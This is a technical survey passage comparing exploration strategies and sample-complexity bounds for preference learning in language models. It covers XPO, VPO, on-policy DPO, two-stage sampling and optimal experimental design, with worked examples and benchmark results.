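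In its second phase, SpannerSampling repeatedly fits a reward to the labelled data and samples from the policy that this reward implies. It ignores the estimated reward advantage of any response that the first phase left too uncertain. The number of rewards it collects is of order

R²d² / (β · min(ε, β)),

up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on C. The number of generated responses does grow with C, and so does the cost of using the finished policy. To produce one answer, the algorithm draws on the order of C responses from π_ref and rejects nearly all of them. A token-by-token version replaces C with the largest ratio at a single token, which can be 2 when the ratio for a whole response of H tokens is 2^H. It requires the best policy to have a linear form at every token, which linear rewards do not guarantee.

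### Optimism, and how XPO adds it to DPO

A pessimistic learner scores each policy by the least favourable reward that fits the labels, while an optimistic learner uses the most favourable one. If that reward is right, the optimistic learner gets a high value. If it is wrong, the learner tries responses that turn out badly and uses their labels to correct the mistake. Either way, it doesn't stay ignorant of a response that could be good.

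The usual way to implement optimism is to compute how uncertain each reward is and add a bonus, which is impractical for a language model. The algorithm in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, called XPO, gets the same effect from one extra term in the DPO loss. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a response y from the current policy and a second response ỹ from π_ref.
2. Ask a labeller to compare them.
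3. Choose the policy π that minimizes α · Σ ln π(ỹᵢ) + (DPO loss on all comparisons so far), where the sum runs over all the responses drawn from π_ref.

The extra term rewards a policy for moving probability away from responses that π_ref has already produced. To see why this is optimism, recall that the best policy satisfies

β · ln(π*(ỹ)/π_ref(ỹ)) = r(ỹ) − J(π*).

If we treat any other policy as the best policy for some reward, the same equation gives its implied value. Lowering π(ỹ) raises that value. The term therefore favours policies with a high implied value, while the DPO loss keeps them consistent with the labels. The weight α sets the balance between the two.

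In the two-response example, with π_ref and π* as the candidates, the DPO losses are equal after one a–a comparison. But ln π(a) is about 0 for π_ref and −10 for π*, so XPO picks π* for any positive α. It compares b with a in the second round, whereas Online DPO would take 11,000 rounds on average to make that comparison.

Now suppose that b is no better than a. Then π_ref is the best policy, and following π* loses 1.0 per round through the KL penalty. Labellers split evenly between b and a, and each comparison of the two adds, on average, 0.43 more to the DPO loss of π* than to that of π_ref. But the extra term gives π* an advantage of 10α in every round, including rounds when the learner follows π_ref and sees only a. Over T rounds the learner therefore tries b about 10αT/0.43 ≈ 23αT times. The theory sets α proportional to 1/√T, so the number of wasted rounds grows like √T and the average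 value lost per round shrinks like 1/√T.

### What XPO needs instead of coverage

The guarantee for XPO assumes that the best policy is among N candidates. With probability 1 − δ, the best policy it finds has a suboptimality of at most order

(V + R) · e^(2R) · √( C_cov · ln(NT/δ) · ln²T / T ),

where V is β times the largest absolute value of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the candidates. Reaching ε thus takes on the order of C_cov · ln N/ε² comparisons, ignoring the reward scale and other logarithms.

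C_cov, the coverability of the candidates, measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover them all, whereas the usual coefficient measures how well π_ref covers them. In the two-response example, data split evenly between a and b would cover every policy with a ratio of at most 2, so C_cov is at most 2. The ratio against π_ref is about 22,000. The learner doesn't need to know the best distribution.

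XPO therefore does not need coverage from π_ref, but it does need a limited set of candidate policies. If there are a million responses, and for each one a candidate policy that nearly always gives it, C_cov is about a million. A learner that has no information about how the responses are related must then try most of them.

The paper's more general theorem replaces C_cov with the sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC). Let δ_t(y, ỹ) be the error in the reward difference that policy π_t implies for a pair. The SEC is the largest possible value, over all sequences of T candidate policies, of

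Σ_t (average of δ_t on new pairs)² / max( V², (t − 1) · average of δ_t² on earlier pairs ).

New pairs combine a response from π_t with one from π_ref. A term in the sum is large only when π_t is accurate on all the earlier comparisons but still makes large errors on its own responses. The learner could not have detected such errors in advance, and the SEC limits how much they can accumulate. In the two-response example, little such error can accumulate, because once a labeller has compared b with a, any remaining error about b counts in the denominator.

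The SEC is at most of order C_cov · ln T. For linear rewards, it is at most of order d, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of responses. In that case, the suboptimality falls like √(d²/T).

The proof rests on an exact identity:

J(π*) − J(π_t) = (average of β · ln π_t(ỹ) − β · ln π*(ỹ), with ỹ from π_ref) + (average of δ_t on new pairs).

The extra term in the XPO loss limits the first part. The SEC bounds the second part in terms of errors on earlier pairs, which the DPO loss keeps small.

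XPO's guarantee still contains the factor e^(2R), because the logistic curve flattens at large reward differences. This factor is 7.4 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. The extra term also makes the loss nonconvex, which makes computation harder. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm that explores only by sampling from the linear family can always keep both the number of labels and the running time polynomial. The result holds even if the running time may grow with exp(1/β), but it assumes a standard conjecture about the hardness of logic problems. The proof encodes a logic formula in the features, so that finding a policy that produces informative responses amounts to satisfying most of the formula's clauses. The result does not apply to SpannerSampling, which discards samples and ignores uncertain rewards, so its responses do not come from a policy in the family. Both results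 are worst-case, and gradient descent on the XPO loss may still work well on ordinary problems.

The experiment in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* gives only weak support for the theory. It started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ran three large rounds of collection, with a preference model as the labeller. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3 for the same procedure without the extra term. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored 27.2 against 24.9. The paper warns that a different random seed can move such scores by 3 or 4 points, which is more than either gain. The experiment also drew both responses from the current policy, which the paper says can lead to poor exploration. It set α to 0.00001 or less, and to 0 in the last round.

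### Exploring in the wrong direction

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), which Cen and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies optimism to a reward model. As Li and Yan describe it, the online version draws both responses from the current policy and then fits the reward r that maximizes

(log-likelihood of the labels) + α · J*(r).

J*(r) is the value the best policy would have if r were the true reward, measured relative to a fixed calibration policy. The calibration policy has the same role as the baseline in offline pessimism. Among rewards that fit the data about equally well, the learner chooses the one with the largest J*(r).

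With a minus sign in front of α, the learner chooses the reward whose best policy has the lowest value, which is pessimism. If the set of rewards that fit the labels is convex, the best policy for that reward also has the highest worst-case value over the set, because J is linear in the reward and concave in the policy. The same term can therefore be used for both online and offline learning, with its sign changed.

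XPO's extra term is a special case of J*(r). If r is the reward that a policy π implies, J*(r) equals −β times the average of ln π under the calibration policy, plus a constant. Choosing π_ref as the calibration policy gives XPO's term.

Li and Yan show that VPO's way of choosing pairs can make optimism backfire. In their first example, one response has reward 1 and two have reward 0. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, so coverage is excellent, and the calibration policy mostly gives the good response. With probability 4/9 the first pair misses the good response, so the learner has no data comparing it with the other two. Optimism then sets the bad responses' rewards as high as possible relative to the good one, and the next policy almost never produces the good one. VPO goes on comparing the two bad responses with each other, which gives no information about how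 either compares with the good one.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this can last for about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan prove that it lasts that long with probability at least 16% for any α, and the learner loses about 0.93 in each round. An offline learner with pairs drawn from π_ref would do much better, because four in every nine pairs would compare the good response with a bad one.

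XPO avoids this trap by drawing the second response from π_ref, but this can make two high-reward responses hard to tell apart. In Li and Yan's second example, π_ref nearly always gives a response with reward 0, and two rare responses have rewards R and R − 2. With R = 10, the better rare response beats the common one 99.995% of the time and the other beats it 99.97% of the time. Comparisons with the common response therefore almost never distinguish the two rare ones, although a direct comparison would favour the better one 88% of the time.

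Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, such a learner can keep losing at least 0.01 per round for up to min{κ, e^R/2} rounds, where κ is one over the probability of each rare response. When this happens and β = 0.1, the learner splits its answers between the two rare responses and loses about 0.93 per round. The result is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which contains e^(2R), and shows that an exponential dependence on R is unavoidable for this sampling rule. XPO's bound contains no factor of exp(1/β), so Li and Yan are too harsh on XPO when they include it among earlier algorithms with an exponential dependence on terms such as R/β.

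Their own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and it uses the current policy for calibration when it fits the next reward. As the policies improve, each new response faces a stronger opponent, so its labels carry more information. With one prompt and A possible responses, the regret after T rounds is at most

(τ + κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · (a polynomial in A, R and ln T).

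Here τ and κ describe how well π_ref agrees with people. If e^(r) is at least τ times as large for one response as for another, π_ref must give the first response at least 1/κ of the probability it gives the second.

The bound depends on κ only through κ^β. If π_ref gives the good response with probability exp(−1/β), then κ is about exp(1/β) and κ^β is about e (2.7) for every β. At β = 0.1, a density ratio of 22,000 therefore multiplies the main term by less than 3. However, the rate in T is slower, with an exponent (β+1)/(β+2) of 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1, against the usual 0.5. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without exponential constants must have a slower rate of this kind. Their theorem also treats responses as unrelated, and its bound is polynomial in the number of possible responses, which is useless for a language model unless some shared structure reduces that number.

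### How greedy sampling can succeed without exploration

Wu and colleagues prove that a learner with no exploration bonus can have low regret. In each round their learner draws one response from the policy that would be best if its current reward estimate were correct, and a second response from π_ref. It then refits the reward by maximum likelihood. For rewards between 0 and 1 under the Bradley–Terry model, Wu and colleagues bound the regret by a multiple of

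e^(1/β) · d_E · ln(NT/δ),

where N is now the number of candidate rewards. The eluder dimension d_E is the largest total uncertainty that T successive pairs can have, given the pairs before them, and it plays much the same role as the SEC. Earlier work had needed optimism to reach regret of order ln T.

This works because the KL penalty keeps every policy the learner might want within a factor of e^(1/β) of π_ref. Sampling from π_ref will eventually produce every response that matters, and the factor e^(1/β) in the bound accounts for the wait. XPO's guarantee corresponds to a regret of order √T, which grows faster than ln T but has no such factor. Setting all other constants to 1 shows how long the logarithm takes to win:

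| β | e^(1/β) | Rounds until e^(1/β) · ln T falls below √T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3,700 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 5.3 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 340 billion |

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The two-response example shows that a greedy learner cannot avoid exponential growth altogether. Let b have reward 1, and suppose the learner considers only 0 and 1 as possible rewards for b. Until b appears, both fit the labels equally well, so a greedy learner may settle on 0, for which π_ref is the best policy. At β = 0.1, its regret is then 0.069 per round for an average of 11,000 rounds, or about 760 in total. For small β, the total is roughly 0.35 · β · e^(1/β). Any regret bound that holds however the learner breaks ties must be at least this large. With the same two candidates, XPO would choose the optimistic one after the first comparison.

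The simulations by Wu and colleagues don't test this regime, because they used six responses and β = 1, where the exponential factor is only 2.7. As the theory predicts, greedy sampling did about as well as optimism, with slightly higher total regret. Foster and colleagues likewise note that Online DPO needs few labels when the range of the rewards is smaller than β.

The two guarantees also allow the learner different targets. Wu and colleagues fix β, and the learner aims for the best policy under that penalty. A developer who cares only about reward would let β shrink as the data grow, but the factor e^(1/β) would then quickly outgrow the logarithm. XPO's bound has no such factor, so β can shrink with T, and the bound then applies to the reward itself.

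Even the logarithm disappears if the learner only has to find the top-ranked response, each round adds a pair drawn from π_ref, and the candidates satisfy the margin condition described earlier. The expected loss then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so a greedy learner's total regret stays bounded however large T becomes. But the bound on the loss starts to shrink only after a number of comparisons proportional to 1/g², where g is again the gap in fit between the true reward and the nearest wrong candidate, and g is tiny when the good response is rare. For example, let the reward of b in the two-response example be either 2 or −2, with β = 0.1. Only about one pair in 11,000 compares b with a, so g is about 0.00014 and 1/g² is about 50 million. The true wait is much shorter, since b appears after 11,000 comparisons on average and a few appearances are enough to show which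 reward is correct.

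## What refreshing the comparisons with the current policy saves

On-policy collection fails when the current policy almost never produces the responses that matter. Suppose instead that π_ref produces them rarely, but often enough that a few thousand comparisons contain some. The developer can keep sampling pairs from π_ref, or retrain and sample the next pairs from the new policy. The lower bounds for Online DPO don't distinguish these options, because they only measure how long a good response takes to appear. Kim and colleagues prove a separation between the two options after a good response has appeared.

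### The setting

They study policies of the form

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩),

where the features φ(y) have length at most 1 and the parameter θ has length at most R. The reference policy has θ = 0, and the best policy has an unknown parameter θ*. By the closed form for the best policy, the reward of y is β⟨θ*, φ(y)⟩ plus a constant, so rewards differ by at most 2βR. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the labeller's preferences differ from those of the people the developer cares about, the learner converges to the labeller's.

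The learner's error is the distance ρ between its parameter and θ*. Kim and colleagues write ε for this distance, but here ε means suboptimality. Suboptimality equals β times the KL divergence of the learned policy from the best one. That divergence is at most ρ², so ε ≤ βρ². With β = 0.2, a parameter error of 0.1 lowers the value by at most 0.002.

Let C(r) be the largest feature-based coverage coefficient, as defined earlier, that π* can have against any policy whose parameter lies within r of θ*. At r = 0 the sampling policy is π* itself, so C(0) = 1, and C(r) is at most e^(2r). The parameter of π_ref lies within R of θ*, so C = C(R) bounds how badly π_ref covers the best policy.

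### The price of staying with the reference policy

The offline learner gets n labelled pairs drawn from π_ref and may process them in any way. Kim and colleagues prove that on some problem the learner's parameter error is at least of order √(C/n), ignoring factors of d. Reaching an error of ρ on such a problem therefore takes at least on the order of C/ρ² comparisons.

The hard problem has one common response and d rare ones, each with its own feature. With d = 10 and R = 8, π_ref gives the common response 99.1% of the time and each rare response about once in 1,100 samples, and C is also about 1,100. The best policy is nearly uniform over all eleven responses. Half of the rare responses have a reward slightly above the middle and half slightly below, and the learner has to find out which.

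In 98% of pairs, both responses are the common one, so comparing them gives no information. Each rare response appears in only about 2n/C of the n comparisons, so its reward is uncertain by roughly √(C/n). The number of ways to split the rare responses into better and worse grows exponentially with d. By Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can identify one of many hypotheses from limited information, a learner with too few comparisons therefore picks the wrong split at least half the time.

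The bound applies to every method that learns from pairs drawn from π_ref. Kim and colleagues say that for data from another model, that model's coverage replaces π_ref's.

### How one batch improves the next

On-policy DPO, the online learner in the comparison, is a batched version of Online DPO. In each round it draws n labelled pairs from its current policy and fits a new policy to that batch alone. The loss always measures the new policy against π_ref rather than the previous round's policy, so every round has the same target, π*.

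If the current parameter lies within r_k of θ*, then with high probability the next one lies within r_{k+1}, where

r_{k+1}² = (constants) · C(r_k) / (β²n).

The right-hand side contains the coverage at the current radius. A smaller radius means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and the next radius smaller again. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

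For example, ignoring constants, let R = 5, β = 0.2 and n = 2,500, and suppose the coverage coefficient grows smoothly from 1 at r = 0 to 1,000 at r = 5.

| Batches so far | Radius around θ* | Coverage coefficient at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 79 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 1.2 |

After four batches the learner has used 10,000 comparisons and its error is 0.11. The same formula with all 10,000 pairs from π_ref gives 1.6. The first batch is by far the least efficient, but it only has to make the second one better. (The theorem also requires the radius after the first batch to be at most 1/(2β), which is 2.5 here. A first batch of 4,000 would meet that.)

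The error stops falling at about √(1/(β²n)), which is 0.1 in the example. Once coverage is close to 1, the remaining error comes from the randomness of the labels, and only a larger batch can reduce it.

### How large the separation is

Kim and colleagues conclude that, with β of about 1/R, on-policy DPO reaches a parameter error of ρ in about ln(R/ρ) rounds, each with a batch of max(R²/ρ², C) comparisons, up to logarithms and constants. Offline learning needs C/ρ² comparisons. For C = 1,000, R = 5 and ρ = 0.1, offline learning needs 100,000 comparisons, while on-policy DPO needs 10,000, in four batches of 2,500. These values only illustrate the formulas, since in the hard problem C reaches 1,000 when R is about 8.

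The paper describes the result as "an exponential separation in overhead", where overhead means the factor that multiplies C, which is 1/ρ² offline and ln(R/ρ) online. The total number of comparisons doesn't shrink exponentially, because the online total still contains R²/ρ². As ρ goes to zero, both totals grow at least as fast as 1/ρ².

The offline figure is also too low for this comparison, because the proof of the lower bound sets β = 1, while the online result takes β to be about 1/R. Labels depend on rewards, which are β times the parameters, so at β = 1/R each comparison carries about 1/R² as much information about θ. Repeating the proof with this β raises the offline requirement to R²C/ρ² and widens the separation.

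Kim and colleagues also show that on-policy DPO doesn't need the logarithmic number of full-size batches if C(r) grows faster than r². The learner starts with a batch of order C, shrinks the batches as coverage improves, and finishes with one batch of order R²/ρ². The number of rounds then doesn't depend on ρ. The next table uses C = 1,000 and R = 5 and leaves out constants and other logarithms.

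| Parameter error ρ | Offline, as printed (C/ρ²) | Offline with β = 1/R (R²C/ρ²) | On-policy, equal batches | On-policy, shrinking batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 2.5 million | 10,000 | 3,500 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 250 million | 1.75 million | 251,000 |

Compared with the corrected offline figure, the saving from the last method grows from a factor of 25 to about 1,000, which is C, the maximum possible. The saving is smaller with equal batches because every round collects as many comparisons as the final precision requires.

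The formulas become simpler in terms of suboptimality. Substituting ρ² = ε/β gives

- offline: about C/(βε)
- on-policy: about C + 1/(βε).

Coverage multiplies the offline cost and only adds to the online cost. (The lower bound converts in the same way, because Kim and colleagues also prove it for the KL divergence. They use the divergence in the other direction, but the two directions nearly agree when the policies are close.)

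Refreshing the data doesn't remove the first C, since the first batch has to come from π_ref. This term hardly matters when C is small compared with 1/(βε), but when C is huge it accounts for nearly all the comparisons needed, and only deliberate exploration or better-chosen pairs can avoid it. With rewards on a fixed scale, R grows like 1/β and C can grow exponentially with R, so a weak penalty can easily make C the largest term.

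### Conditions and constants

The batch size in the theorem also contains the factor

52 · e^(4βR) · d/λ,

when distances are ordinary Euclidean ones, along with a logarithm. Each part deserves a separate look.

The exponential factor comes, as it usually does, from the flat ends of the logistic curve, since rewards can differ by as much as 2βR. Taking β to be about 1/R keeps the factor constant, and when βR = 1 it is e⁴, or about 55. Kim and colleagues interpret this condition to mean that the true rewards are bounded, and note that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. But a small β doesn't help if the rewards are spread out. With a reward range of 4, where labellers prefer the best response to the worst 98% of the time, the factor is about 3,000. With a range of 10, it is about 490 million. If βR isn't constant, the proof still gives on-policy DPO an advantage when β is below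 about 1/4 and ρ is well below e^(−2βR).

The number λ is the smallest variance of the features in any direction under the best policy. It is at most of order 1/d, and it shrinks when the best policy concentrates on a few responses. In the jumper example, we give each response its own feature and ignore the direction that adds the same constant to every reward. At β = 0.5 the best policy spreads its probability over all three responses, and λ is 0.11. At β = 0.1 it puts 99.8% of its probability on y₃, λ is about 0.00000015, and the guarantee is almost six orders of magnitude weaker.

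Much of this comes from measuring error in the parameter. If the best policy almost never gives y₁, an error in that response's reward barely affects the value, yet it counts in full towards ρ. The hard problem avoids this difficulty because its best policy is nearly uniform, but a language model's best policy usually isn't. Kim and colleagues can drop λ and C by mixing in pairs from a specially designed distribution, which the next section covers.

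With d = 10, λ = 1/10 and βR = 1, the constants come to about 284,000 before the logarithm. For C = 1,000 and a radius that halves in each round, the theorem would require a batch of about 35 billion comparisons. At these values, the number of comparisons proved sufficient online falls below the proved offline minimum only if C is at least in the tens of millions. So the separation is a result about growth rates. The constants in the upper bound are probably very loose, and 10,000 comparisons may be closer to the number needed, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

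### Two batches can be enough

An earlier result already showed that coverage can add to the cost instead of multiplying it. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* analyses a scheme with just two batches:

1. Draw m pairs from π_ref, have them labelled, and fit a reward by maximum likelihood.
2. Compute the policy that would be best if this reward were correct, draw n pairs from it, and have those labelled too.
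3. Refit the reward on all m + n comparisons and return the best policy for it.

The scheme reaches suboptimality ε when m is of order D²/β² and n is of order 1/(βε), so the total m + n is of order max(D²/β², 1/(βε)). These orders omit the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards and a factor of e^B, where B bounds the rewards.

D² is another measure of coverage. It compares how large the squared difference between two candidate rewards can be at a single response with the variance of that difference under π_ref. If D² is small, no candidate can be accurate on typical responses from π_ref and badly wrong on a rare one.

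The first batch only has to be large enough to estimate the reward to within β at every response, up to a shared constant. The fitted policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), so an error of at most β changes any response's probability by at most a factor of e². The fitted policy therefore covers the best policy, and a second batch sampled from it has a coverage coefficient bounded by a constant. The loss is of order 1/β times the average squared reward error on that batch. This squared error falls like 1/n, so n only has to be of order 1/(βε) for a loss of ε.

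In the jumper example with separate features, D² is at most about 100, since π_ref gives y₃ once in a hundred tries. With β = 0.5, the first batch needs about 400 comparisons, ignoring constants. For ε = 0.001, the second batch needs about 2,000, while offline learning needs C/(βε), or about 23,000 with C = 11.7. At ε = 0.05, two-stage sampling needs 440 comparisons in total and offline learning needs 470, so the advantage almost disappears. Two-stage sampling helps when the developer wants a precise answer, because a loose target may not justify a first batch large enough to estimate every reward accurately.

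With more rounds, the first batch can be smaller. The two-stage proof needs an error of at most β after the first batch, but on-policy DPO needs only enough improvement to start shrinking the radius. In the running example (β = 0.2, ε = 0.002), with D² set equal to C = 1,000, the two-stage scheme needs about 25,000 + 2,500 comparisons, while on-policy DPO needs 10,000 in four batches. This comparison is rough because both figures are upper bounds and the two coverage measures differ. However, the two-stage theorem doesn't require linear rewards, and the learner keeps the first batch instead of discarding it.

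The second batch can't be much smaller. The same paper proves that for β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, on some problems every algorithm, including online ones, needs at least on the order of ln N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) comparisons, where N is the number of candidate rewards.

The additive form doesn't always hold, though. Under KL-ball coverage, the paper's bound for the same two-stage scheme is the C/(βε) given earlier, so coverage again multiplies 1/ε. The paper leaves open whether this can be improved. Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for greedy sampling. Dividing that regret by the number of rounds gives a sample complexity of order e^(1/β)/ε, so the worst-case density ratio also multiplies 1/ε.

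A small simulation in the same paper compared the two-stage scheme with offline sampling. Prompts were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, each with five possible responses, and π_ref chose among these uniformly. The two-stage learner drew half of its comparisons from π_ref and half from the fitted policy. Over ten repetitions, its suboptimality was much lower than that of offline sampling with the same total number of comparisons. The experiment supports the idea that refreshed data help, but it provides little evidence about cases where coverage is poor, because π_ref gives each response probability 1/5 and so no density ratio can exceed 5.

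### Does coverage have to multiply the offline cost?

For the separation to hold, no offline method can have an additive cost. The lower bound of Kim and colleagues establishes this for linear softmax policies and pairs from π_ref. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, reach the same conclusion by another route. Their main setting has numeric scores instead of comparisons, with responses drawn from π_ref. They prove that every offline learner needs at least on the order of

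C · ln N / (βε)

samples on some problem, where C is now the largest density ratio of the best policy to π_ref. A pessimistic algorithm comes close to this bound, and the paper extends the analysis to Bradley–Terry comparisons with similar rates in ε.

"Close" left a gap. The algorithm's guarantee uses a version of D² averaged over the best policy, and in the worst case this exceeds C by a factor as large as the number of prompts S times the number of responses A. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, closed the gap for problems in which prompts and responses are unrelated to one another. Their algorithm averages the scores of each response, subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the response appears more often, and reweights π_ref by the result. Up to logarithms, it needs

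S · A · C · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²)

samples, and no offline algorithm can do better in the worst case. The first term in the minimum applies when ε is below β. The second is the familiar rate without a KL penalty, and the hard problems behind it have many equally good responses. The feedback is again a numeric score, so the result doesn't directly settle the exact dependence for comparisons.

The factor of C arises under the KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues show that if the developer instead uses a penalty that is strongly convex in the ratio π/π_ref, such as the chi-squared penalty, an offline learner needs on the order of ln N/(βε) samples. This bound has no coverage coefficient, and the learner doesn't need pessimism to achieve it.

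The jumper example shows how that is possible. Let the penalty be β = 0.5 times the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under π_ref. The best policy then has π(y)/π_ref(y) = 1 + (r(y) − 0.51)/(2β), where 0.51 is the average reward under π_ref. For y₃ this ratio is 2.5, compared with 11.7 under the KL penalty, so the best policy gives y₃ only 2.5% of the time instead of 11.7%. The penalty for moving far from π_ref is large enough to keep even the best policy where the data are plentiful. The developer avoids the problem of poor coverage by accepting a more modest goal, whereas refreshing the comparisons keeps the original goal.

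### Experiments on language models

Kim and colleagues ran two experiments, both with a fixed reward model as the labeller.

The first experiment used TL;DR summarization, with Pythia-1.4B as the starting policy and a reward model based on Pythia-6.9B. In each of five rounds, the on-policy learner generated two summaries per prompt, had the reward model label them, and ran DPO with β = 0.1. The offline learner trained for five passes over the first round's pairs. A version of GPT-5 judged the summaries against those of the starting model. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy learner's win rate and reward score rose over the rounds, while the offline learner levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

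Both learners started from the same pairs, so the comparison is cleaner than many earlier ones. But the on-policy learner received five batches of labels and the offline learner received one, whereas the theorem compares them at an equal number of labels. A third learner, trained on five batches from the starting model, would have shown how much of the gain came from better responses and how much from more labels.

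The second experiment tested general chat. It started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, took prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to label preferences. It also tested preference distillation, which trains the policy on the reward model's estimated probability that one response beats the other, instead of on a single random label. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0%.

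| Method | Offline, three passes | On-policy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% |

On-policy DPO finished 4.2 points ahead of offline DPO, or 2.4 points ahead without the length correction. Changing only the random seed can cause gaps of about this size, and the chat results include no measure of variation between runs. The steady improvement for both methods is better evidence than any single gap. On six tests of general ability, the two methods scored about the same, although offline DPO scored 1.6 points higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

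A separate theorem covers distillation, in which the reward model gives the learner its score difference directly. The learner doesn't have to average out random labels, so its error falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n until it reaches the reward model's own error. Kim and colleagues note that when rewards are linear, the learner can recover the parameters exactly from enough score differences and needs no further rounds. Distillation showed no advantage in the experiment, where its length-controlled score was slightly below DPO's in every round.

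They also tested their claim that it matters which policy the penalty measures distance from. REBEL, which fits the policy to score differences, penalizes distance from the previous round's policy. If every round solves its problem exactly, the policy after K rounds is proportional to π_ref · exp(K·r/β). That is the best policy for a penalty of β/K on distance from π_ref, so the effective penalty shrinks with each round and the policy concentrates on the top response. In the chat experiment, REBEL's score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts part of the reward already built into the policy reached 44.1% in the fifth round and was still improving. These differences are in the predicted direction but small enough to be noise.

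## Whether comparisons must be adaptive or only well chosen

On-policy DPO introduces both choice, meaning control over which responses labellers compare, and adaptivity, meaning that earlier labels influence later comparisons. The new policy produces responses that π_ref rarely gives, and the labels from earlier rounds determine which responses those are. In the jumper example, choice without adaptivity was enough.

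The term "active learning" often covers both adaptive comparisons and comparisons that are well chosen but fixed in advance. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists ten works as active learning. Some choose each pair using the previous answers, and at least one fixes every pair before the first label.

### A prompt that random sampling misses

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that labelling randomly chosen prompts can fail. Their example has N prompts with two responses each, and a reward that is linear in two features. At every prompt but one, the better response's features minus the worse response's are (1, 0). At the remaining prompt, the difference is (−½, √3/2). The true weights are θ* = α · (½, √3/2), so the better response's reward is α/2 higher at every prompt.

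Suppose the developer labels T random prompts, with T far below N. With α = 2 ln(N − 1), each label is right with probability 1 − 1/N. With probability at least 1 − 2T/N, the sample excludes the odd prompt and all the labels are correct. The maximum likelihood estimate among weights of length at most α is then (α, 0), which picks the wrong response at the odd prompt. With a million prompts and 1,000 labels, this happens at least 99.8% of the time, and the loss at the odd prompt is 13.8.

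Das and colleagues measure the loss at the worst prompt. Averaged over the million prompts, the loss is only 0.000014, so the result hardly matters to a developer unless they must get every prompt right.

Avoiding the failure does not require adaptivity either, because the developer can replace the thousand random comparisons with two chosen in advance. The developer knows the feature differences before labelling starts, so can see that the odd prompt points in a direction that no other prompt covers, and can label it along with one ordinary prompt. Both labels are right with probability about 1 − 2/N, and the estimate is then exactly θ*, because θ* lies midway between the two feature differences.

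Das and colleagues propose active preference optimization (APO), which picks the prompt and pair with the greatest uncertainty in each round. Labels affect this choice only through the current reward estimate, which determines how much weight each past comparison gets. The loss at the worst prompt falls like d · √(κ/T), ignoring logarithmic factors and the reward scale, where κ is one over the smallest slope of the logistic curve across the possible reward gaps. In the example above, κ is about N², so the guarantee gives no useful bound until T is at least on the order of N². The two theorems therefore don't prove a separation on the same problem.

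The version of APO that Das and colleagues ran on language models measures uncertainty from feature differences alone, like the exploration rule of Zhu and colleagues, so a developer could compute the whole list of comparisons in advance. In a test with GPT-2 and film reviews, a reward model trained on 250 chosen comparisons was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random ones. In a second test, on helpfulness and harmlessness data, both methods used 2,000 comparisons, and the policy trained on the chosen ones won 60% of the time. More than half of the training pool in that second test consisted of near-ties that Das and colleagues had added, which favours careful selection.

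### Designing the whole batch in advance

The general form of the two-comparison remedy is called G-optimal design. A design w gives each available feature difference b a share w(b) of the comparisons. Let

V(w) = sum over b of w(b) · b bᵀ.

The variance of the estimated reward gap for b is proportional to bᵀV(w)⁻¹b divided by the number of comparisons. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest value of bᵀV(w)⁻¹b over the available pairs. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this minimum is d, however many pairs there are.

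In the example with 1,000 prompts, the number for each of the two directions is one over its share of the labels:

| Share of labels on the odd prompt | Variance factor, ordinary prompts | Variance factor, odd prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (random prompts) | 1.001 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 1 in 2 (G-optimal) | 2 | 2 |

If the reward gaps are small, the standard error at the odd prompt after 1,000 labels is about 2 with random prompts and 0.09 with the design. But the design raises the standard error at the ordinary prompts from 0.063 to 0.09.

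*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a guarantee for preference data. The method starts from a pool of prompts with several responses each. It approximates the design with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the most uncertain pair. Labellers then judge all T pairs in one batch, and the learner fits the reward once. If the features and weights have length at most 1 and T is at least d², the expected loss at the worst prompt is of order d/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the pool or on how often π_ref gives each response.

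They also prove that, for d ≥ 16 and T ≥ d², every algorithm loses at least

d · e^(−5) / (4√T)

on some problem. The proof adds up the information from each comparison in a way that stays valid when earlier answers decide the later pairs. In the worst case over linear rewards, adaptivity can therefore improve on a single well-designed batch only by constants and logarithms.

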